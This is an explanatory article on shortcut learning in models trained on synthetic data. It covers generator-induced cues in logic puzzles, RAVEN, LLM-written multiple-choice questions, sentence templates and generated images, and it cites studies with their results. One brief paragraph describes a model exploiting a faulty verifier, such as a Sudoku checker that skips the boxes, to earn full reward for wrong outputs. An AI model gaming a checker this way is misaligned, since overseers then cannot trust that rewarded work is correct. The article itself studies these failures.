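# Shortcut learning in models trained on synthetic data

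## Synthetic data, generators and shortcuts

Synthetic data are training or test examples that a computer produces rather than ones people collect from the world. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses the term for the output of software simulators, data augmentation and generative models, which is roughly the common usage. Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets the right answers by a rule its developers didn't intend, and that rule stops working once the examples change. Synthetic data can lead to shortcut learning because every method of producing examples leaves regularities in them, and some of those regularities predict the answer.

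Suppose a developer wants to train a model to do simple logic. She writes a program that generates puzzles, each with a list of facts and if-then rules followed by a statement. The model must answer "true" if the statement follows from the list and "false" if it doesn't. For a true puzzle, the program includes a chain of rules that proves the statement, then adds some irrelevant rules as padding. A false puzzle usually gets only the padding, so true puzzles are longer on average, though she didn't intend this. Say 98% of the true puzzles have more than ten lines, and 98% of the false ones have ten or fewer.

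A model trained on 10,000 of these puzzles can answer by counting lines. It will also score about 98% on the next 10,000, since the same program generates them, and the developer may well conclude that her model can do logic. If a colleague then changes the program so that every puzzle has fifteen lines, the model will answer "true" every time, and it will score 50% if half the puzzles are true.

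In this example, the program is the *generator*, a term that also covers simulators and models that produce examples or environments. The *synthetic distribution* is the probability of each example the generator can produce. The *sampling procedure* is the order and rules by which the generator draws the parts of an example and its label. Here, the program picks "true" or "false" first and then builds a puzzle with that answer. A *cue* is any property of an input that a model can use to choose its output. The chain of rules and the line count are both cues, but the line count is a *spurious cue* because it predicts the right output under one generator and is irrelevant to the intended task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on spurious cues and works only while they correlate with the right output.

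A dataset can contain spurious cues without the model trained on it learning a shortcut, because a shortcut is in the model rather than the data. The developer's second batch of puzzles was an *in-distribution test*, which uses new examples from the same generator and settings as the training data. Her colleague's fifteen-line puzzles were a *changed-generator test*, which keeps the same task but uses examples from a different sampling procedure or generator. The developer's conclusion was about a *capability*, the ability to do the intended task under all the conditions the claim covers.

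The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had been studying under older names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language but was actually watching his questioners' faces. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training images were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use the object's location and ignore its shape, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once location no longer matched category.

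A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), traces such correlations either to the world itself or to how the data was collected. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a water background would predict "waterbird" even in a perfect sample of the world. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from data collection. When a generator produces the data, the collection process is code or a prompt, which the developer can change.

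### The intended function and its rival

Write x for an input, f for the intended function (so f(x) is the correct output), g for some other rule, and D for the synthetic distribution. Let A be the set of inputs on which the two rules disagree, that is, all x with g(x) ≠ f(x). The error rate of g under the generator is then the probability that D gives to this set:

error of g under D = D(A) = Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

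A shortcut is a rule g for which D(A) is close to zero, although A may be enormous. In the invented example, A consists of the long false puzzles and the short true ones, and D(A) is 0.02. An in-distribution test measures only D(A), so a larger test set just estimates the same small number more precisely.

Take a second distribution D′ over the same kind of puzzle. The correct answers haven't changed, so f is the same function, but the error of g is now D′(A), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The error is 0.5 for the fifteen-line puzzles and would be 1 for a generator that produced only short true puzzles and long false ones.

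The maximum damage depends on how much more weight D′ puts on the disagreements than D did. If no input is more than C times as likely under D′ as under D, then D′(A) is at most C × D(A). With C = 2, the line counter's error is at most 4%. With C = 50, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit the error at all.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove careful versions of this for two-class classifiers trained on synthetic data and then applied to real data. They assume that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both. If the real distribution never exceeds the synthetic one by more than a fixed factor, the usual guarantees of learning theory still hold. If some real inputs lie in regions the generator never samples, the guarantees fail. A flexible enough class of models then contains one that is nearly perfect on the synthetic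 data and nearly as wrong as possible on real inputs from those regions, and no amount of further synthetic data can rule it out. They also constructed such a classifier, using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs. Its error rate was 99.25% on the real photographs and at most 0.5% on the generated images.

That classifier is a deliberate worst case. Odunlami and colleagues found that errors on synthetic and real images rose and fell together across a varied set of ordinarily trained networks. The mathematics shows that a bad g can still score well under D. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces such a g, which depends partly on which rules a network learns most easily.

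### Covering every example, and making each kind likely

A generator can be unsafe even if it can produce every possible example, meaning that D(x) is greater than zero for every x. If the number of possible puzzles is finite, the factor C is then finite too, but it may be a million, which would make the guarantee useless in practice.

Suppose the line-counting program can in principle print any puzzle, but only one puzzle in a million breaks the link between length and truth. A training set of 10,000 puzzles would then have about a 1% chance of containing such an exception, so the data would probably contain no evidence against counting lines. At the original rate of 2%, there would be around 200 exceptions. A model could learn from those, or it could keep counting lines and incur a small loss.

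*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows the same gap in a real set of puzzles. It defines a closed space of logic problems with between 5 and 30 predicates (properties such as "happy" that a character may or may not have) and up to four rules per predicate. If problems were drawn uniformly, so that each had the same chance, over 99.99% of the sample would have exactly 30 predicates and 120 rules, because there are vastly more distinct large problems than small ones. A model would practically never see a small problem, even though every small problem could be drawn.

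Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other sampling procedures. One draws the facts and rules first and then works out the label. The other assigns truth values first and then draws facts and rules that fit them. Both can produce every problem in the space, but with different probabilities. Under the rules-first procedure, well over half of the problems with more than 40 rules are true. This makes the number of rules a *statistical feature*, a summary of an example that correlates with its label, like the line count in the invented example. The correlation comes from the logic of the problems rather than a coding error, because adding a rule can only increase what can be proved. It should therefore appear in any collection of such problems that isn't built to prevent it.

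A generator therefore needs to be likely to produce examples on which f and a given shortcut disagree. Each possible shortcut has its own disagreement set, and Zhang and colleagues argue that logic problems have potentially countless statistical features, which are very hard to remove together.

### Four kinds of generator

The first kind consists of templates and programs. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) describe each of their 400 training environments as an input template, a problem generator and a program that checks answers. For a sorting task, the generator draws a list of numbers and inserts it into the template, and a higher difficulty setting gives a longer list. For Sudoku, it can draw a complete solution and blank out some cells. They note that such a program "defines an implicit parameter distribution". The distribution is implicit because the programmer decides how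 to blank out cells, and this determines which puzzles are common, but usually nobody works out which ones those are. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 such generators, with settings for difficulty, structure and surface style such as variable names.

Language models and image models are the second kind of generator, which works from a prompt or a source text instead of code. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a synthetic corpus derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, as a replacement for the separate stages of data on which a language model normally trains. Researchers cannot determine the synthetic distribution of these generators by reading a program, so they can only draw samples and look for patterns of wording or texture that correlate with the label.

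Simulators and interactive environments, the third kind, produce situations in which a model acts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment by its hidden states, the actions it permits, the rule by which actions change the state, the observations it returns and the rewards it gives. An *agent* is the system that chooses the actions, and its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. Some developers write environments in code, and others train a neural network to predict what the agent would see next. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses 1,000 environments written in code and backed by databases, and reports that agents trained only in these did well on three benchmarks built by other means. What agents learn in generated environments can therefore carry over to other environments. But an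 agent's choices affect which situations it meets, so the distribution it learns from depends on its policy as well as on the generator.

The last kind is real data with altered parts. GooseReason-0.7M is a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions made by hiding a passage in a real document and having a language model invent wrong replacements. The right option is always the original text, so a model could in principle pick whichever option reads least like machine output. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for such a cue with a *surface-only classifier*, a simple model that receives only features without task meaning, in this case five statistics such as the share of rare words. It separated original from generated options only slightly better than chance (0.562, where 0.5 is guessing).

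Xin then trained one small language model on the original questions and another on a version with all the options paraphrased or restyled, and tested both on questions in which one wrong option kept its telltale style. Accuracy dropped by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, so the weak cue had produced no visible shortcut. I would not rely much on this result alone, because each model was trained only once, for sixty steps, and they scored 28% and 30% on the ordinary four-option questions, barely above guessing. They had learned so little overall that they had little chance to learn a shortcut.

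### How models train on generated examples

In *supervised training*, the model receives inputs together with the right outputs. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the right one, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and receives a number called a reward. Training raises the probability of the actions that led to higher rewards, without giving the model a correct output to copy.

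In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program called the *verifier* checks the model's output and sets the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as possible verifiers. In a typical step, the model produces several answers to the same problem, the verifier scores each one, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem, which is one reason generators with a difficulty setting are attractive.

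All three methods score the output. A model that answers "true" by counting lines gets the same low loss or reward as one that answers "true" by constructing a proof, unless the developer can also check the proof.

RLVR needs many problems with checkable answers, and developers now generate a large share of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists about 85,000 training tasks for agents. Nearly two thirds had generated prompts, and 4,417 of those also ran in generated environments. In one of these tasks, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A program can easily check such a plan, though finding one is hard. Another AI agent assembled the database and wrote the tools, the task, a solution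 and the checking program.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from the later stages of training to better synthesized data and environments, used with a standard optimization procedure. This is the developer's judgement of its own work, but if it is even roughly right, recurring patterns in generators' output now strongly influence what reasoning models and agents learn.

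### Failures that resemble shortcuts

A model that *memorises* has stored its training examples and has no basis for answering new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, such a model fails the in-distribution test, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut passes it but fails when the distribution changes. A model that has learned the intended rule passes both tests. Generators are good at preventing memorisation because they can supply fresh examples indefinitely, but they don't prevent shortcuts, since the fresh examples carry the same cue.

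An *honest failure on harder inputs* is more difficult to distinguish from shortcut learning. A model may follow the right method and still make more mistakes in a twelve-step proof than in a three-step one. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved their generators from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 33.8% on graph problems and 71.9% on code. They suggest that models may be applying solution templates, but a model that reasons correctly and makes occasional mistakes would also show such a drop. A cleaner comparison changes only the suspected cue and keeps the difficulty fixed. This is hard to do, because padding a false puzzle with irrelevant lines also gives the model more to read. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) reports that research on fake-speech detectors had no formal criterion for deciding whether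 a fall in performance came from a spurious correlation or from a genuine mismatch between the two sets of data.

*Exploiting a faulty verifier* is another distinct problem, because the rewarded output is wrong. If a Sudoku checker tests the rows and columns but not the boxes, a model could learn to fill in illegal grids and receive full reward for them. Fixing the checker would remove that reward on the same puzzles, but it would not affect the line counter, whose rewarded answers were correct.

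## How a generator leaves cues that predict the answer

Length predicted whether a puzzle was true because the line-counting program built true puzzles differently from false ones. Generators in actual use create similar cues, usually in steps that look harmless or even careful.

### Wrong options made by editing the right one

A multiple-choice question needs plausible wrong answers, and an easy way to make them is to alter the right one. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset of 70,000 visual puzzles, used this method. Its puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, works out the rules the rows follow (each row might add one shape, say) and picks the missing panel from eight options. The generator computes the right panel from the rules, then makes each of the seven wrong options by changing one of that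 panel's attributes, such as shape, size or colour.

Here is a smaller version with four options and three attributes:

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour | Attributes shared with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | triangle | large | grey | 4 |
| B | square | large | black | 4 |
| C | triangle | large | black | 6 |
| D | triangle | small | black | 4 |

Anyone can tell that C is the right answer without seeing the grid. Most of the options are triangles, most are large and most are black, and only C has all three properties.

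The same count works for eight options with k attributes. The right panel shares k − 1 attributes with each of the seven others, for a total of 7(k − 1). A wrong option also shares k − 1 with the right panel, but only k − 2 with any wrong option that had a different attribute changed. Its total can match the right panel's only if all seven edits changed the same attribute. Picking the option most like the others is therefore almost always correct.

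In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the answer options alone, without the puzzle grids. CoPINet, a network designed for this type of puzzle, still chose the right panel more than 90% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

In I-RAVEN, a repaired version of the RAVEN dataset, the generator picks three attributes and one alternative value for each, then offers all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations as answer options. Each value appears in exactly half the options, and every option shares the same number of values with the rest, so counting shared values no longer singles out the answer. CoPINet's accuracy fell to near chance when the grid was hidden. Even with the grid visible, it solved fewer than half of the repaired puzzles, compared with over 90% of the originals.

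Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2021) introduced another repaired version of RAVEN, called RAVEN-FAIR, in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*. Its generator creates each new wrong option by editing one chosen at random from the options it already has, including the correct answer, so the wrong options are no longer all edits of the correct answer. The correct answer is in the pool from the start, though, so on average it is edited more often than options added later, and it may still be slightly easier to guess from the options alone. I-RAVEN's symmetric construction rules this out.

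### Options written by a language model

A language model that writes a multiple-choice question also assigns the right answer to a letter. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write about 1,000 questions each in five school subjects. The Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, the Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and the Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models underused D.

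The bias score adds up how far each letter's share of the correct answers is from 25%, so it is 0 for an even spread and 1.5 if one letter is always correct. It ranged from 0.23 for a small Mistral model to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.66. Half of that is the amount by which the favoured letters, B and C, exceeded their even share of 50%, so together they held about 83% of the correct answers. A solver that always chose the more common of the two, without reading the questions, would score at least 41%.

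When Tang and colleagues told the models to balance the answer letters, the bias shrank. It nearly vanished for some reasoning models on questions about news articles and pictures, but smaller models still had trouble balancing the letters. Shuffling the options afterwards with a program is more reliable, because the shuffle doesn't depend on which option is right.

The question and the answer's letter may also be linked in a subtler way. Tang and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the letter before the model had written any options. The probe did better than guessing even when they had asked the model to balance the letters. In one small Llama model, shifting the activations along a direction computed from examples moved the answer from A to B in up to 22% of cases, compared with 8–10% for random directions. But a model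 trained on the finished questions sees only their text, and the experiment didn't test whether the text alone reveals the letter.

Shuffling also does nothing about options that are too easy to dismiss. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that flawed reasoning still ends at the right option as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the chance that the model picks the right option despite flawed reasoning, because the others look bad. The quality of the wrong options can matter more than their number. If λ is 0.2, flawed reasoning is rewarded 74% of the time with ten options that are easy to dismiss (s = 0.9), but only 34% of the time with two options when the wrong one is tempting (s = 0.3).

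To test this, Guo and colleagues cut the questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, down to two options. One version kept the wrong option that a reference model had chosen most often, and the other kept the one it had chosen least often. They trained models on each version by RLVR and tested them on ten-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% after training with the most-chosen wrong options and 49.4% with the least-chosen. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% and 39.9%, respectively.

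This is consistent with the models having learned to eliminate wrong options instead of reasoning, but they may also have learned very little. If the wrong option is obviously wrong, nearly every attempt earns the reward, so the model has little to learn from. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The experiment also selected among existing options rather than having a model write new ones. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined options that a model had written. To make an older benchmark harder, MMLU-Pro's creators had used a language model to add options meant to be wrong. Accuracy fell, but some of the added options were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one right answer.

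One of their examples offers Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can as answer options. The can is the only drink, so a solver might pick it as the odd one out. This cue is the opposite of the one in RAVEN, where the right answer was the option most like the rest. Making the wrong options more or less similar to the right one therefore doesn't by itself remove such cues, because either change can reveal the right answer.

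A solver might also look at the four options, guess that the question was about recycling, and answer the guessed question. Balepur and colleagues don't count this as a harmful shortcut. They had three strong models answer from the options alone and also guess the question, and they flagged an item only if the models got the answer right and the question wrong. This distinction seems sensible for ordinary-language questions, where the options carry information about the topic. The RAVEN result would still count as a harmful shortcut, because counting shared attributes doesn't involve guessing the rules of the grid.

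### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Language models also reuse sentence structures. Earlier research found that certain sequences of parts of speech (such as adverb, verb, proper noun) recur in training data and that models trained on that data repeat them. If a generator uses one structure for questions about geography and another for questions about films, the structure reveals the topic, which narrows down the possible answers.

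In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately linked sentence structure to the type of fact expressed, to test the effect on a model. They took pairs from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, sorted them by relation (country, occupation, genre and so on), and gave each relation its own sequence of parts of speech. They wrote two wordings for each sequence by hand, had Claude Sonnet produce more, and checked the results. They kept all the wordings vague, such as "X has a fundamental association with Y", so that no single word would reveal the relation. They then trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 of these sentences and tested whether each model could complete a pair in its usual sentence structure and in one borrowed from another relation.

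The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of pairs in the usual shape and 51% in a borrowed one. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, fell from 94% to 40%, so greater size did not prevent the drop. Replacing key words with their opposites had little effect as long as the shape stayed the same, and all three models still scored at least 90%. But shape alone wasn't enough. When Shaib and colleagues filled it with random words of the right grammatical kind, accuracy was between 13% and 24%.

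These results show that models can learn to depend on sentence shape, but they are weaker evidence that models prefer shape to meaning. A person in the data might have a birthplace, an occupation and a religion, and the wording was so vague that only the sentence's shape indicated which one was meant. A model therefore had to use shape to do well in training.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in models they hadn't trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instructions made by inserting examples into fixed templates that differ by task. On one task, judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on reworded "in-domain" templates and 48% on reworded versions of the others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it was trained on this data.

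For this comparison, however, they couldn't see exactly which pairs of example and template a model had trained on, so they counted a pair as in-domain if the model answered it correctly. A model that was merely sensitive to wording would also do better on rewordings of prompts it had got right than of prompts it had got wrong. Some of the drop must come from this selection, and it is hard to say how much. The planted version gives a more trustworthy result, though it is more artificial.

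### When the expected cue stayed weak

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), Zhang and Pavlick tested whether a model's own bad habits appear in the data it writes and become stronger in the next model trained on that data. They expected that this would happen. Their test used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (*entailment*), contradicts it or leaves it open.

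A model using the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This often works, but "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". HANS, a test set from 2019, consists of examples built to expose reliance on this heuristic and two similar ones.

Zhang and Pavlick trained the language model Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, to write new examples. The prompt gave the label first, and the model then wrote a pair of sentences to match. Writing sentences to fit a label could exaggerate overlap, and overlap did become more common. Among the roughly 1.8 million generated examples, it occurred in 3.9% of those labeled entailment, compared with 1.6% of the entailment examples in MultiNLI.

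But full overlap also became more common under the other two labels, so it became only slightly more predictive. Based on the paper's counts, about 90% of the original examples with full overlap were entailments, compared with about 92% of the generated ones. Over 96% of the generated entailment examples didn't have full overlap, so relying on it couldn't have helped a model much.

They then took six copies of Llama-2-7B, already trained on between zero and 391,722 original examples, and trained each further on up to 73,080 generated ones. Only one of the six clearly showed the pattern they expected, with scores rising on the ordinary test and falling on HANS. HANS scores also fell noticeably for the copy with the most prior training, but not steadily as the amount of generated data grew. Further training on original examples nearly always helped HANS scores more, or hurt them less, than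 further training on generated ones.

A control experiment used generated examples selected so that every entailment had full overlap and no other example did. Accuracy on the HANS examples where overlap misleads then dropped towards zero. This shows that the model could learn the shortcut when overlap predicted the label, which makes the mild result on the unfiltered data more informative. These results cover one habit in one fairly old model, and another habit could behave differently. Still, knowing that a model wrote the data isn't enough to conclude that the data strengthens the model's biases without counting how often the cue appears with each label.

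### Traces in generated images

Image generators also leave traces, such as slight blurs, odd textures, and fine detail with the wrong statistics, and they make content errors. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which of these flaws make classifiers trained on generated images perform worse.

One study further trained CLIP, a widely used image model, to recognise aircraft types. Training on 139,000 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised its accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%. Training on the same number of real pictures, retrieved from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, raised it to 82.7%. The generated aircraft had blurred edges and the wrong number of engines or wheels, details that a classifier needs to distinguish an Airbus A320 from related aircraft.

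To separate the two, Geng and colleagues added random noise to each real photograph and had the generator, Stable Diffusion, remove it. The resulting picture has the same subject and layout but carries the generator's traces. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise is added, and so how much of the picture the generator regenerates.

Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday object categories, accuracy barely changed until the strength reached 0.5. Even at 0.5, training on the treated photographs worked much better than training on pictures generated from scratch. For aircraft, this held at strengths of 0.6 and above, even though the treatment visibly damaged engines and wheels. Geng and colleagues suggest that the treated photographs kept the originals' overall composition, which was still useful. The traces therefore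 explain part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from differences in what the pictures show.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training sets for 200 ImageNet categories with thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. The newer models followed prompts more faithfully and made more attractive pictures. But when the prompt was just the category name, classifiers trained on the newer models' pictures tended to do worse on real photographs than those trained on the older models' pictures. The researchers tested texture by limiting a classifier to patches of nine by nine pixels, and shape by replacing each picture with a depth map. The gap between generated and real training data was much smaller for shape than for texture. Prompting with detailed captions improved the shapes but hardly helped the textures.

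Many image generators work on a compressed form of a picture and expand it at the end. To isolate the effect of this process, Adamkiewicz and colleagues also compressed and expanded real photographs without generating anything, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. With the compressor from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for classifiers that saw only the fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Part of the trace therefore comes from compression and expansion, regardless of what the picture is meant to show.

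A trace like that is not yet a spurious cue, because if every training picture has the same odd texture, it can't help a classifier tell cats from dogs. The trace can do harm by destroying useful detail, but that is a different problem from shortcut learning.

The prompt is a more likely source of shortcuts, because it contains the label. A generator that receives only the word "flute" may draw every flute in the same style and setting. Consistent with this, Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures easily, while classifiers trained on the generated pictures did badly on real ones. They took this as a sign that the generated categories form tight, well-separated clusters, unlike real ones. This is good evidence that the dataset is narrow but only suggestive evidence of a shortcut, because their measurements don't identify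 which properties the classifiers used.

### When one class is real and the other generated

The traces become dangerous when a developer uses generated examples more for one class than for another. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of healthy lungs and only 100 of diseased ones, and generates 900 more diseased scans to balance the classes. The rule "generated means diseased" is then right for 1,900 of the 2,000 scans and wrong only for the 100 real scans of diseased lungs. The rule would be 95% accurate on a test set with the same mixture, but in the clinic, where every scan is real, it would label every patient healthy.

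In general, let q be the generated share of one class and r the generated share of the other. If the classes are equally large, a rule that looks only at origin has accuracy

(1 + |q − r|) / 2.

For the hospital, q is 0.9 and r is 0. The accuracy falls to 50% when q equals r, so the fix is to generate healthy scans in the same proportion, even though the hospital already has plenty of real ones.

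The rule needs a network that can tell the two origins apart, which seems to be easy for images. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that a network trained specifically to distinguish real from generated versions of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, separated them clearly. A network trained to recognise the objects in the real photographs represented real and generated pictures in largely overlapping ways. Detecting traces of the generator did not help that network with its task, but it would help a network trained on the hospital's labels.

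Odunlami and colleagues built a worst-case classifier that used the same difference. They trained it with correct labels on the generated pictures and wrong labels on the real ones, so it could fit the labels only by treating the two groups differently. In a separate test, their classifier for telling generated pictures from real ones was highly confident, though not always right.

Text can reveal less about its origin, as Xin's audit of original answers mixed with generated ones showed. Detectors of generated images are meant to use such traces, because the label they predict is the image's origin.

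### Which steps read the label

For any cue c and label y, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(y | c) = Pr(y) × Pr(c | y) / Pr(c).

The cue doesn't help predict the label if Pr(c | y) is the same for every y. A developer can therefore check whether each step of a generator uses the label or anything that depends on it. RAVEN's editing step did, because it always started from the correct panel. The choice of letter did too, because the model had access to the correct answer when it wrote the question, and the hospital's decision about which scans to generate also depended on the label. Shuffling works because it assigns the letters without using that information. If the model is asked to balance the letters instead, it still chooses them with access to the correct answer.

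Some generation steps have to use the label. A model asked to write an entailment must produce different sentences from one asked to write a contradiction, or the label would be wrong. Developers can't remove this dependence. They can only check which other properties changed along with the meaning, as Zhang and Pavlick did for overlap.

A generator can leave cues even when it determines the label last. In the rules-first logic puzzles, no earlier step uses the label, but the number of rules still predicts it.

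## Logic puzzles from two sampling procedures

Zhang and colleagues designed logic puzzles that suit a study of shortcuts, because each has one indisputable answer that a short algorithm always finds. They generated the puzzles with two sampling procedures. A language model trained on puzzles from one procedure did very well on new puzzles from that procedure but often failed on puzzles from the other.

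### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues call their space of possible puzzles SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has some facts, some if-then rules and a query, which is the statement to judge. Here is a tiny example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
- Rules: If kind, then patient. If patient and tired, then quiet. If quiet and rich, then famous.
- Query: Is Alice quiet?

*Forward chaining* solves such a puzzle by applying the rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. In the first round, "kind" gives "patient". In the second, "patient" and "tired" give "quiet". A third round adds nothing, because no fact or rule makes Alice rich. "Quiet" is now a known fact, so the answer is "true". The answer for "famous" would be "false", which only means that the facts and rules don't prove it.

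Actual SimpleLogic puzzles have up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, written in a fixed template. The adjectives' ordinary meanings don't matter, so a puzzle may include the rule "If glamorous, then careless". The *reasoning depth* of a true puzzle is the number of steps in its shallowest proof, which is two in the example. For a false puzzle, it is roughly how far a solver must search before every possible proof has failed. Depths range from 0 to 6.

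### A network that can solve every puzzle

The model was BERT, an older language model from Google that reads a whole text at once and can be trained to output a label. It is a *transformer*, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step passes information between positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately.

If BERT were too small for the task, its failures would say little about shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by working out by hand a set of parameters that solves the puzzles. In their construction, the first layer turns each rule into a list of up to three conditions and a conclusion. Every later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Its attention step looks up whether each condition has been proved, and gives it a value of at least 0.8 if so and at most 0.2 if not. With S as the sum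 of the three values, the layer then computes

10 × [max(0, S − 2.3) − max(0, S − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, S is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion counts as proved. If any condition fails, S is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

A BERT with n layers can handle n − 2 steps this way, so the standard 12-layer version can handle ten. Zhang and colleagues programmed these parameters into BERT, and it solved every puzzle.

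The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them, or even keep them if it starts with them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 result by Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors. He started a transformer from parameters that solved a logic problem exactly, and found that further training on examples of that problem could make it inexact.

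### Rules first or labels first

*Rule-Priority* works out the label last:

1. Draw the number of adjectives, rules and facts.
2. Draw each rule at random, with one to three conditions and a conclusion.
3. Draw the facts and the query at random.
4. Run forward chaining to find out whether the query is true.

*Label-Priority* starts from the labels:

1. Draw the adjectives and arrange them in levels.
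2. Mark each adjective true or false at random.
3. Give each adjective above the first level a rule whose conditions come from the level below and carry the same mark.
4. Add random rules, but reject any that would lead from true conditions to a false conclusion.
5. Use the true adjectives on the first level as the facts, and draw the query at random. Its mark is the label.

These labels are always correct because each true adjective has a chain of rules leading down to the facts, and no rule leads from true adjectives to a false one. The third step also gives false adjectives above the first level a rule that looks like part of a proof but can never apply.

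Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each procedure, 80,000 of each depth, and trained BERT on each set and on a mixture of the two. They tested the model trained on the mixture on a third set, LP*, from a version of Label-Priority they had altered slightly to give puzzles more alternative proofs on average. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
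|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

BERT scored 99.0% on deep Label-Priority puzzles after training on that procedure, so the drop from 95.5% to 57.3% doesn't mean the puzzles are too hard for it. The model trained on Label-Priority gives even clearer evidence. On Rule-Priority puzzles it did worst at depth 2, where it was barely better than chance, and improved as the puzzles got deeper. A solver that reasoned correctly but made occasional mistakes would do best on the shortest proofs.

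Mixing the two procedures didn't solve the problem either. The resulting model handled both kinds of puzzle but scored 55.2% at depth 6 on LP*.

*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the BERT experiment and got similar results. A model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles had 50.0% accuracy on depth-6 Label-Priority puzzles. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports a related failure with puzzles in which the model must detect contradictions among statements such as "All p are q". Models trained on specially constructed contradictions with chains of two to six statements did well on chains of ten but poorly on randomly generated puzzles. So a model can solve longer problems than those it trained on and still depend on how the generator built them.

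### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule never removes a proof and may complete a new one, so Rule-Priority puzzles with many rules are more often true than those with few. About half of the puzzles with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80.

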